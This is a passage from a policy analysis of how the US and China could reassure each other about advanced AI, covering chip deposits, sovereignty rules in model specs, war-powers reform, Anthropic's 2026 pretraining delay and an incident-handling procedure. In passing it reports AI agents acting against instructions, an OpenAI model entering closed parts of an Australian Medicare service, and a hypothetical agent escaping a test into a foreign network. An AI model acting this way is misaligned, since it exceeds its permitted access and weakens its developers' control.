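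Spending could still help indirectly. Patell and Guest suggest that voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the country had already spent a lot on it, which would raise the reputational penalty.

### Chips held in another country

A deposit works better than a sunk cost because a leader loses the deposit if it breaks its promise. In the model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise if the deposit and the reputational penalty together are worth at least G, so in the earlier example the deposit would have to be worth 80. Patell and Guest find deposits promising because deposits don't depend on voters wanting to punish a broken promise, or on other countries keeping any influence over a dominant state.

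One proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips as a deposit in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Money would make a worse deposit because the United States would expect it back on some date, and an aggressive government could wait for the refund before striking. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because their owners can still use them. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit a fixed time after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

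The deposit would have to be enormous. Sanctions of $600 billion seemed too small a penalty for a state whose economy AI had made ten times larger, and matching even that sum would take 20 million H100s at $30,000 each. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so their owners would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artifacts.

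A dominant state might also take its chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, so that the state would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time. This works only if the host can recognize a breach within hours and is willing to defy a newly dominant power.

The arrangement is also weak on secrecy and security. The host's technicians would have physical access to machines running leading models, and its government could cut off the chips in an unrelated dispute. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed that American data centers abroad can be vulnerable to attack. Companies already run large data centers in other countries, so the physical part of the plan is possible now, but the forfeiture rule is speculative.

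### Writing restraint into AI models

AI developers write documents, usually called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to these documents that models should respect other countries' sovereignty. A model that followed such a rule would refuse to help plan a conquest or design a weapon for one.

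Developers could add the rule now, and publishing its text would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. But a rival would have little reason to trust it. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to rule out, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily train a rule away. The government could make it somewhat harder to get around the rule by auditing every copy without it, letting very few people use those copies, and making any change to the text public. A rival would still have to check that the military uses a copy with the rule, and that no secret model exists without it. Spending money on making models obey would prove little, because developers want obedient models anyway.

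Patell and Guest call a much stronger version a "foreclosure guarantee," an act that makes it impossible or nearly impossible for a state to break its promise. The government could guarantee that its models lack dangerous abilities or that they always refuse to use them. Nobody knows how to make models refuse that reliably. Even a model that did only medical and materials research might make a discovery that engineers could turn into a weapon, and hardware that blocked particular abilities would have the same problem.

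The guarantee would also have to carry over to each new generation of AI. Since models help to build their successors, each would have to refuse to help build one without the rule. That could be dangerous, because developers' ability to change a model's goals is an important protection against losing control of it. The same technique could also lock in a badly chosen rule. Because of these risks, a rival might worry more about an accident, even if it worried less about conquest.

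### Giving Congress more control

The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, and new weapons designed with AI would probably fall under them. For some of these programs, the defense secretary can waive normal reporting and inform only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for AI-designed weapons, pledging to use the weapons only in response to aggression, and giving the Pentagon's policy chief a role in talks with foreign governments about them.

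Congress could also tighten its control over the first use of force. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking Congress, reporting them within 48 hours under a law that normally requires hostilities to end within 60 days. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under that law. If presidents had to consult Congress first, members could object, and ignoring their objections would hurt a president politically.

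Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A first strike run by AI could fall outside that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

Covert action has looser rules. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins. But the president can limit the notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give it afterward "in a timely fashion," a phrase with no fixed meaning. Most members of Congress might never find out. Patell and Guest suggest setting a deadline and informing more committees when a covert operation amounts to a use of force.

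All of these changes could be made now because they need only new laws or Pentagon rules. The laws would also help with the risk that later leaders will be more aggressive, because a new president can't repeal them alone. But Congress passed none of the war powers bills that Patell and Guest cite from 2014, 2021 and 2023, and a rival might expect Congress to approve a strike that had already succeeded. New rules for secret AI weapons could also lead rivals to suspect that the United States has some. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk.

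### Weapons that can only defend, and automatic punishment

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields," weapons with built-in limits on their use in an attack. A shield might fire only after its sensors had detected aggression. The coded locks on American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, but they restrain individual officers, not the government.

Patell and Guest list several conditions that active shields would have to meet. The rival would have to be sure that the locks worked and that no unlocked replacements existed. The shields would have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons. The sensors would have to be impossible for either side to fool, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would be tempted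 to propose a test that it secretly knew how to beat. A limit on where a weapon works would be easier to agree on, because the weapon would only need to detect its own location.

A purely defensive weapon can still be frightening, because a state protected by a perfect shield could attack with any other weapons it had kept. Missile defenses that could stop a retaliatory strike are among the inventions that worry Hendrycks and colleagues most.

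Automatic degradation would punish a first strike instead of preventing it. If agreed evidence showed that the United States had struck first, a switch might cut the power to its main military data centers, or lock its weapons or financial systems. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule, under which United Nations sanctions would return if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognize the result, so even an automatic penalty can depend on governments to enforce it.

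A physical switch would avoid that problem, but a rival could shut down American military computers by faking evidence of a first strike. Accidental shutdowns would be dangerous too. If the switch had a 1% chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be about 10%. An override would protect against mistakes, but a government that had really struck first could also use it. The United States could also build new systems without the switch.

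Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept either mechanism today, and they doubt that it clearly should.

| Measure | Available now? | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held abroad | Foreign data centers, yes; forfeiture, no | The deposit is too small, or its owner takes it back |
| Sovereignty rules for models | The text, yes; reliable obedience, no | Somebody trains the rule away |
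| More control for Congress | Yes | A president ignores it, or Congress approves the strike |
| Weapons that can only defend | No | The owner uses other weapons or fools the sensors |
| Automatic loss of assets | No | A false alarm or faked evidence |

They think combining several of the available measures might be enough, since most rivals will doubt whether the United States could gain a decisive advantage at all.

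### Slowing down, sharing and keeping pace

Patell and Guest ask how a state could show restraint after gaining an overwhelming lead. A state could also avoid gaining that lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government worried enough about superintelligence to race for it should conclude that the race is too dangerous.

A slowdown makes a decisive advantage less likely whoever is in charge, even though it doesn't prove good intentions. An aggressive leader would slow down too, because it would rather accept a delay than suffer an attack. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that a government is aggressive and a 40% chance that it will gain such an advantage. The chance of both is 12%, above the 10% threshold for attack in the earlier example. A cap on training that cuts the chance of an advantage to 25% lowers the combined chance to 7.5%, even if the rival's opinion of the government hasn't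 changed.

A cap on chips would be harder to reverse quickly than a pause in training. A government that kept buying chips during a pause could make up much of the lost time afterward. But a rival would have to be able to check the cap, and the government could lift it at any time.

Sharing the benefits of AI gives a rival something to lose. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that other countries would find a share of AI wealth very attractive compared with risking nuclear war, but would need a credible commitment to sharing it. In the threshold rule, anything the rival would lose by attacking adds to c. If shared medicines and access to AI services were worth 5 to the rival, c would rise from 10 to 15 and the threshold from 10% to 15%. Benefits that arrive every month would be more convincing than a promise of wealth after superintelligence, which a dominant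 state could withdraw.

Letting a rival keep pace addresses its fear of falling too far behind. A government could allow more chip exports or encourage its companies to publish their models' weights. Publishing weights is unusually credible because nobody can undo it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu is one engineer and doesn't speak for Beijing, but published weights would address his complaint better than a pledge would.

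They would also reach terrorists and careless developers, which would alarm a rival that fears an accident. Exporting more chips would reverse current American policy.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), no safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier training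 pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI had followed incidents in which AI agents took real-world actions against instructions.

Anthropic also announced that it is moving more than 100 additional staff, including several senior researchers, from capabilities work to safety and security. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.

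The six-week pretraining delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates this effect.

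The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, the group estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI research automation by about two months and office work automation by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and they come from a model of events that haven't happened.

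The delay was still commercially significant. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But such a delay can matter very little to a rival government, which cares about the whole country's lead, because other American developers can keep training in the meantime.

### What Beijing could infer

A foreign government would first have to establish that the delay was real, which is hard to do from outside. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic was between rounds of pretraining anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. The METR evaluators who work inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the delay, but Beijing has no particular reason to trust them.

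Anthropic also had domestic reasons to announce the training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, as control of Congress was about to change. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation that would bind Anthropic's competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains that a reputation for responsible practices helps the company recruit, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. These motives would give Anthropic reason to announce a delay even if it had no interest in reassuring China, though they don't make its concern for safety insincere.

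Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 9% chance that the American government is aggressive. If a company would announce such a delay 20% of the time under a restrained government and 18% of the time under an aggressive one, an announcement lowers the estimate only to 0.0162 ÷ (0.0162 + 0.182), or about 8%. The delay is better evidence about the company. If Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic is careless, and a careful company would be four times as likely as a careless one to announce the delay, the estimate falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. The delay may therefore reduce Beijing's fear of an accident, but it is very weak evidence of whether Washington wants to dominate China.

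Better security for the model's weights could look threatening. It protects against criminals and careless copying, but it also makes it harder for China to steal the model or sabotage the project. A rival that relied on those options would lose one way of catching up.

The rest of the essay makes the delay even less reassuring. Amodei writes that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he wants the United States to maintain its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei, in answering the worry that China would race ahead during an American slowdown, also backs three bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts.

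This combination had already drawn Chinese criticism in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips to China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Chinese government criticized it within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the criticism to the commerce ministry, and *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) attributes it to the foreign ministry.

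Chinese commentators also saw commercial motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that these executives' companies were accelerating their work on computing power and new models and their preparations to sell shares. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts argue that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. State media have their own reasons to attack American companies, so these articles may not show what Chinese leaders privately believe. But some Americans shared the doubts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think Anthropic's earlier call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine.

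A stronger signal would come from the American government, cover every leading developer and give Beijing something to check. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China," then negotiating an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would give up far more than a company does in a six-week delay, and China would have a reason to negotiate, because refusing to cooperate could end the pause.

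Amodei's more modest proposal is a law that would make every American developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Beijing could read the law and would probably have some warning of a repeal, since Congress would have to vote on it. Checking that companies obeyed would still require access to their internal records.

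## Handling accidents, suspicions and alleged violations

A government that watches its rival closely will sometimes see things that alarm it. Chip failures, counting errors and model thefts can all look like hostile acts from outside.

| What happened | What a rival may conclude | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware ruins a training run | Somebody sabotaged it | Repeating the work on other machines |
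| A clerk counts double chips as single ones | The declaration is false | Serial numbers and purchase records |
| Criminals steal a model and attack a power grid with it | The model's home country attacked | Access logs, and an early warning from the owner |
| An AI agent escapes from a test into a foreign network | A government sent it | The developer's test records |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. Australia is an American ally, but if the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have had little reason to believe that the model entered by accident.

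AI can also cause a false alarm by misreading events. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN story about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

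### How Washington and Moscow asked questions

The United States and the Soviet Union had separate channels for emergencies, routine notices and complaints. The emergency channel came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one long message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. It used teletype machines because written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. The two governments used it dozens of times, according to the online magazine War on the Rocks. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* off Egypt, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American planes heading there were going to help the ship. The Soviets might otherwise have thought the United States was joining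 the war.

The nuclear risk reduction centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, pass on missile launch notices and other routine treaty messages around the clock. Their designers left crises to the hotline. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks that using similar short, fixed message formats would make governments settle technical and organizational questions about AI in advance. But the nuclear centers report on what governments do themselves, whereas AI companies know far more about their models than any government does. Al-Sayed considers a similar AI center pointless unless governments also regulate the companies and hold them accountable.

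Complaints about cheating went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in December 1972. Its delegations met privately in Geneva, normally twice a year. In 1973, the Americans asked about silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, which might have meant the Soviets were exceeding their limit. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and the Americans accepted this in 1977, after more discussion and intelligence. The Soviets complained that shelters over American silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

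The commission did much worse with a real violation. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited radars of that kind. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The silo question took four years to settle and the radar six. A commission for AI would have to work in days, because the disputed training run would otherwise end before it met.

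### Lines that nobody answered

The United States and China announced a secure line between their presidents in 1998 and added a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008, but both have a poor record. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy note that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China left the military line unused during House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023, when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Calls on the military line also require 48 hours' notice, so it can't be used in the first hours of an emergency.

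Beijing may be leaving crisis calls unanswered deliberately. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that Washington prefers to manage crises after provoking them, while China wants the provocations to stop. On that view, China ignores the calls in protest because answering them would make provocation safer.

A 2020 call between the American and Chinese militaries went better. According to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, Chinese leaders feared an American attack before that year's US presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, phoned a Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and the Chinese side took the call. Beijing may be more willing to answer when it is the side that fears an attack.

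Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, thinks the existing arrangements have helped keep relations stable, though the two governments have applied them imperfectly. It suggests they hold joint crisis simulations. Elmgren and Koh suggest putting an AI channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually among the first to suffer when relations worsen. They would also use the channel for routine exchanges so that staff on both sides know each other.

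### A procedure for bad news

No governments have adopted a full procedure for AI incidents. The procedure below combines Cold War practice with current proposals, and its deadlines are illustrative.

1. Within a few hours of an alarm, the developer copies its logs and saved models and tells its own government.
2. Within 24 hours, that government's duty officer calls the other side's. Each office has a diplomat and an engineer on duty at all times. The caller gives the time and place, describes what is suspicious, asks specific questions and accuses nobody.
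3. The other office acknowledges the call within an hour and gives a time for its first answer. It denies nothing that it hasn't checked.
4. Both sides begin a seven-day pause, described below, and exchange fingerprints of their relevant records, so that neither can alter its own unnoticed.
5. For three days, the two offices trade questions and answers. They then share technical evidence, opening only the records that bear on the dispute.
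6. If one side still has doubts about a declared site, it can ask for a challenge visit within five days.
7. If they still disagree, a panel of engineers, with a chair from a third country, has two weeks to answer a narrow factual question.
8. The governments close the case with a joint note, which records what happened, what each side will change and what nobody could establish.

During the pause, neither side retaliates, breaks into the other's AI systems, deletes records or moves chips out of the site in question, but training continues. If an accusation could stop a rival's training for a week, three accusations would add 21 days to a 90-day run, and governments would have a reason to invent them. The exception is a suspicion that developers have lost control of a model. The run should then stop until they can show that they have control, because continuing it is the danger.

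The first call also shouldn't mention how much damage there was. If the other government did sabotage the run, it would learn from this whether the attack had worked and whether to try again.

The joint note needs a category for unresolved cases. If the panel had to find a government either guilty or innocent every time, it would sometimes condemn an honest one, and after that neither side would refer difficult cases to it. Too many unresolved cases would be a warning sign.

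Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower, voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about shared dangers such as malfunctions and theft by criminals. Other mechanisms would handle attacks that one state blames on another, so accusations would not undermine the channel. But in the first hours, it may be unclear whether a failure is an accident or an attack. Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident would also probably exclude a ruined training run, because it requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A duty office should therefore take every call and pass accusations to a separate commission.

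The procedure depends most on its first step, because a government that doesn't know about an accident can't explain it to anyone. Al-Sayed notes that some recent break-ins by AI models came to light only when companies reported them. Elmgren and Koh agree that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but they would open the channel anyway because building it will take time. That seems right, provided that a law requiring companies to report serious incidents follows soon. Until then, each government could use the channel to ask questions but might be unable to answer the other's.

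### One incident from alarm to closure

Suppose that on March 10 an American company begins the 90-day training run described in the sample notice. On April 20, the model's test scores collapse. Engineers find that errors have been building up since April 9, and security staff discover that a server rented by a Chinese firm connected to the data center's maintenance system the day the errors began. Beijing is an obvious suspect, partly because Washington had notified it when the run would take place.

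In this example, American officials initially think there is a 10% chance that a failure this bad is sabotage. The table shows how the evidence changes their estimate. The percentages are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it after sabotage | Chance of seeing it after an accident | Estimate that it was sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server's connection | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Beijing explains the server within a day | 40% | 80% | 18% |
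| The fault recurs on other machines, offline | 10% | 90% | 2% |

Washington calls Beijing on the evening of April 20 and asks who rented the server, without mentioning the lost work. Beijing replies 18 hours later that the server belongs to a security firm that scans the whole internet for weaknesses, and provides the firm's records. If Beijing had stayed silent or refused to help, the estimated probability that it was guilty would have risen to about 57%. Officials who favored retaliation at anything above 50% would then have prevailed, even though the loss was an accident. If Beijing failed to help 60% of the time whether or not it was guilty, its silence would leave the estimate at 31%.

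On April 21, a newspaper reports that Chinese hackers have wrecked the run, and senators demand a response. American intelligence officers want to search Chinese networks for proof. Chinese security staff would probably notice the search and might think the Americans were preparing an attack. The pause forbids such searches, so the officers have to rely on the evidence they already have.

The company then restarts from a copy it saved on April 8. It has 61 days of work left and 49 days until its deadline, so it needs about 25,000 more chips to finish on time. Chinese analysts see the site's power use jump by a quarter and suspect a second, undeclared run. Washington should have sent an updated notice before the restart. It sends one late, and Beijing makes its own complaint.

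On April 24, engineers repeat the work of April 9 on disconnected machines. The same errors appear, and the engineers trace them to a faulty software update for the network equipment. Beijing, still unconvinced about the extra chips, asks for a visit. On April 29, inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips against the declared list and find that the extra chips came from another hall at the same site.

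Somebody could still have planted the fault in the update, so a panel examines the supplier's records. It finds an ordinary programming mistake and no sign of tampering. On May 11, the governments sign a note closing the case as an accident. The supplier will test its updates for longer, the Chinese firm will register its scanning servers, and Washington will send revised notices before a restart. Either side can reopen the case if new evidence appears.

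### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026 in almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. Both promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026," while the Chinese text refers to AI and says "in November." *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House text doesn't define an incident, and the Chinese sentence doesn't either. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the governments will also speed up work on military crisis communications.

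On September 24, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson declined to confirm the emergency line that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries had by then held a first AI dialogue within their trade talks. A Fudan University analysis notes that trade negotiators meet often and reliably, but predicts that their involvement will pull the AI talks toward export controls. A tariff dispute could shut down an incident line run by the same officials.

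The governments also want different things from the dialogue. China's foreign ministry said after the summit that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that talks must not drift toward global governance, Stan reports.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Chinese foreign ministry gave no date when a reporter asked on October 8 (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*), and EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments still had not announced one. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides would share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI there and may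 count that as the exchange. By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session, a working incident line or rules for using one.

Experts in the United States and China recommend starting small. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes "selective sharing," which could begin with incidents that are already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes emergency contact points between relevant agencies. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that officials need regular access to engineers, because companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have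 the authority.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* goes furthest, proposing a standing body modeled on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' talks on maritime safety. The body would write shared definitions, exchange information, set notification rules and review incidents afterward. Of the measures proposed in these papers, this review is the closest to the Cold War complaints commission, though it would cover incidents and not accusations of cheating.

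Some American arguments for dialogue could discourage Beijing from sharing much. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, as saying that dialogue helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who read that would hesitate to report an accident that exposed a weak point. Fixed forms limited to the time, place and type of event would reveal less.

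## Choosing, ordering and judging a set of measures

An incident channel lets two governments discuss an alarming event, but it doesn't show how many chips each has or what each would do with a decisive lead. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore needs several measures, and the order in which it adopts them matters.

### Eight measures compared

The ratings below are judgments based on arms control history, models and proposals, because rival governments have barely begun to try any of these measures on AI.

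| Measure | Would a suspicious rival believe it? | Does it leak secrets? | Does it help an attacker? | Is it ready? | Fear it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and chip declarations | Large sites, yes; no hidden chips, no | A little | A little, if they omit layouts and the leading project's location | Soon, once companies have to report | Falling too far behind |
| Training notices | Partly | Some | Yes, by giving a timetable | Soon | An ordinary run mistaken for a bid for dominance |
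| Visiting inspectors | On hardware, yes; on its use, no | Some | Some | In a year or two | Chips missing from declared sites |
| Resident observers | As for visitors, but they also catch brief violations | A lot | A lot | In two years or more | Cheating between visits |
| Technical checks | Yes, if both sides trust the equipment | Very little | Very little | In several months to several years | Secret training at a declared site |
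| Pledges | Barely | No | No | Now | Conquest or sabotage |
| Costly signals and binding limits | Spending, no; limits, partly | A little | Chips held abroad are easier to seize or hit | New laws, yes; most others, no | Conquest |
| Incident channel | Only what evidence confirms | A little | A little, if callers don't describe the damage | Agreed, but not known to be working | An accident mistaken for an attack |

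Site declarations rate fairly well even though they look like the riskiest measure. They resemble a list of targets, but satellite images already show where many large sites are. Training notices carry a less obvious risk, because an attacker can learn from one roughly when the run will end, which satellite images can't show.

Resident observers are better than visitors at catching a brief violation, but neither can tell what a computation is for by looking at the chips. Residents also have months to learn a building's weak points and get to know its staff. Residents who stay at the gate, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, would leak much less information but could check only what enters and leaves.

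Of the measures that give a rival real evidence, technical checks leak the least information, but most are far from ready. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sort these checks into approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and that both countries will need more research and testing to find ones they can accept.

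Expensive gestures are no more reassuring than pledges, because an aggressive government would pay for them too. Pledges are still worth making early because they cost nothing and expose nothing.

None of the eight measures does much to reassure a rival that fears an accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States and China share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Research on the safety of leading models began earlier in the United States, so China could learn a lot from the exchange. Sharing tests would make carelessness by either side's developers less likely, though it would not prove that they were careful.

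### What to do first

The first steps should leak little and be easy to undo. A government can stop sending training notices tomorrow, and last year's notices are of little use to an attacker. It can't take back the coordinates of a building. One reasonable order is:

1. an incident channel, a mutual promise not to attack AI projects, and an exchange of testing methods;
2. training notices with approximate places and dates, and regional chip totals;
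3. sealed site lists and a few visits by inspectors;
4. technical checks, with resident observers only at the largest sites;
5. binding limits on training or on the use of AI weapons.

Washington and Beijing are still on the first step. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes their new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The dialogue and channel are not arms control because they limit nothing and include no verification or enforcement.

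Research institutions in both China and the United States support starting small. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and recommends building trust through practical cooperation. One of its commentaries describes misuse by terrorists and other nonstate actors as the clearest place to begin. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favors nontechnical subjects, such as how companies manage risk, because they are less likely to help Chinese developers. It warns that even a few months' technical lead could matter if progress speeds up.

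Record-keeping is an exception to this order, because if nobody tracks chips now, nobody can reconstruct later where they went. Barnett and Scher suggest that tracking the location of all AI chips right away would make secret data centers much less likely. They also raise the idea of an early ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines. Governments could start keeping records now and wait until the third step to share them with each other. Research on verification also has to start early, and the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to prepare for it.

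Making each side's steps conditional on the other's protects both. Suppose that in each round of disclosure a government loses 2 through exposure and gains knowledge of its rival worth 5.

1. A government that accepts its rival's disclosure and gives nothing back saves 2 in that round.
2. Its rival then stops, so the government loses a net gain of 3 in every later round.
3. If r is the chance that the arrangement would otherwise last another round, the later rounds are worth 3r/(1 − r) on average.
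4. Cheating doesn't pay if 3r/(1 − r) is more than 2, which is true when **r is above 40%**.

If the two governments exchanged ten rounds' worth of information at once, a government that cheated would save 20 and have no future exchanges to lose. The reasoning also fails if both know which round is the last. Disclosures should therefore recur indefinitely, as notices and chip counts can.

Making measures conditional on the other side's actions can also keep either side from starting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That month, China's state broadcaster demanded in a post that Washington first prove that its rules bind its own companies, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One way to avoid this is to begin with a measure that benefits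 the side taking it even if the other does nothing. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might gain from doing this alone, since safer Chinese models would be safer for Americans too.

### Two plans for what comes next

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a six-stage path, which it presents as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

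1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Their governments declare limited data on AI hardware and begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports, and give notice of major training runs and releases.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways to check how chips are used.
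4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it, with the safeguards still in place.

The plan starts with cheap, voluntary steps, but it doesn't specify how long each stage should last or what either government should do if the other stops cooperating halfway. Speed matters because the largest data center's computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If the first two stages took three years, that capacity would grow about 35-fold at that rate before the governments had agreed on any limit.

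In the RAND essay that proposes a mutual promise not to attack, Mazarr calls the alternative "Resilient Equilibrium." Mazarr would accept much of the first two stages but rely on resilience rather than limits. The United States would protect its AI infrastructure and prepare its whole society for AI-enabled attacks, for instance by training people to keep essential services running when systems fail.

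The two plans differ at the third stage. The treaty gathers all but the smallest clusters into monitored buildings, where inspectors can count the chips and an attacker can find them. Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the infrastructure, which would protect it from attack but prevent inspectors from counting the chips. Governments can follow the first two stages without choosing between the plans, but they should choose before they start moving chips.

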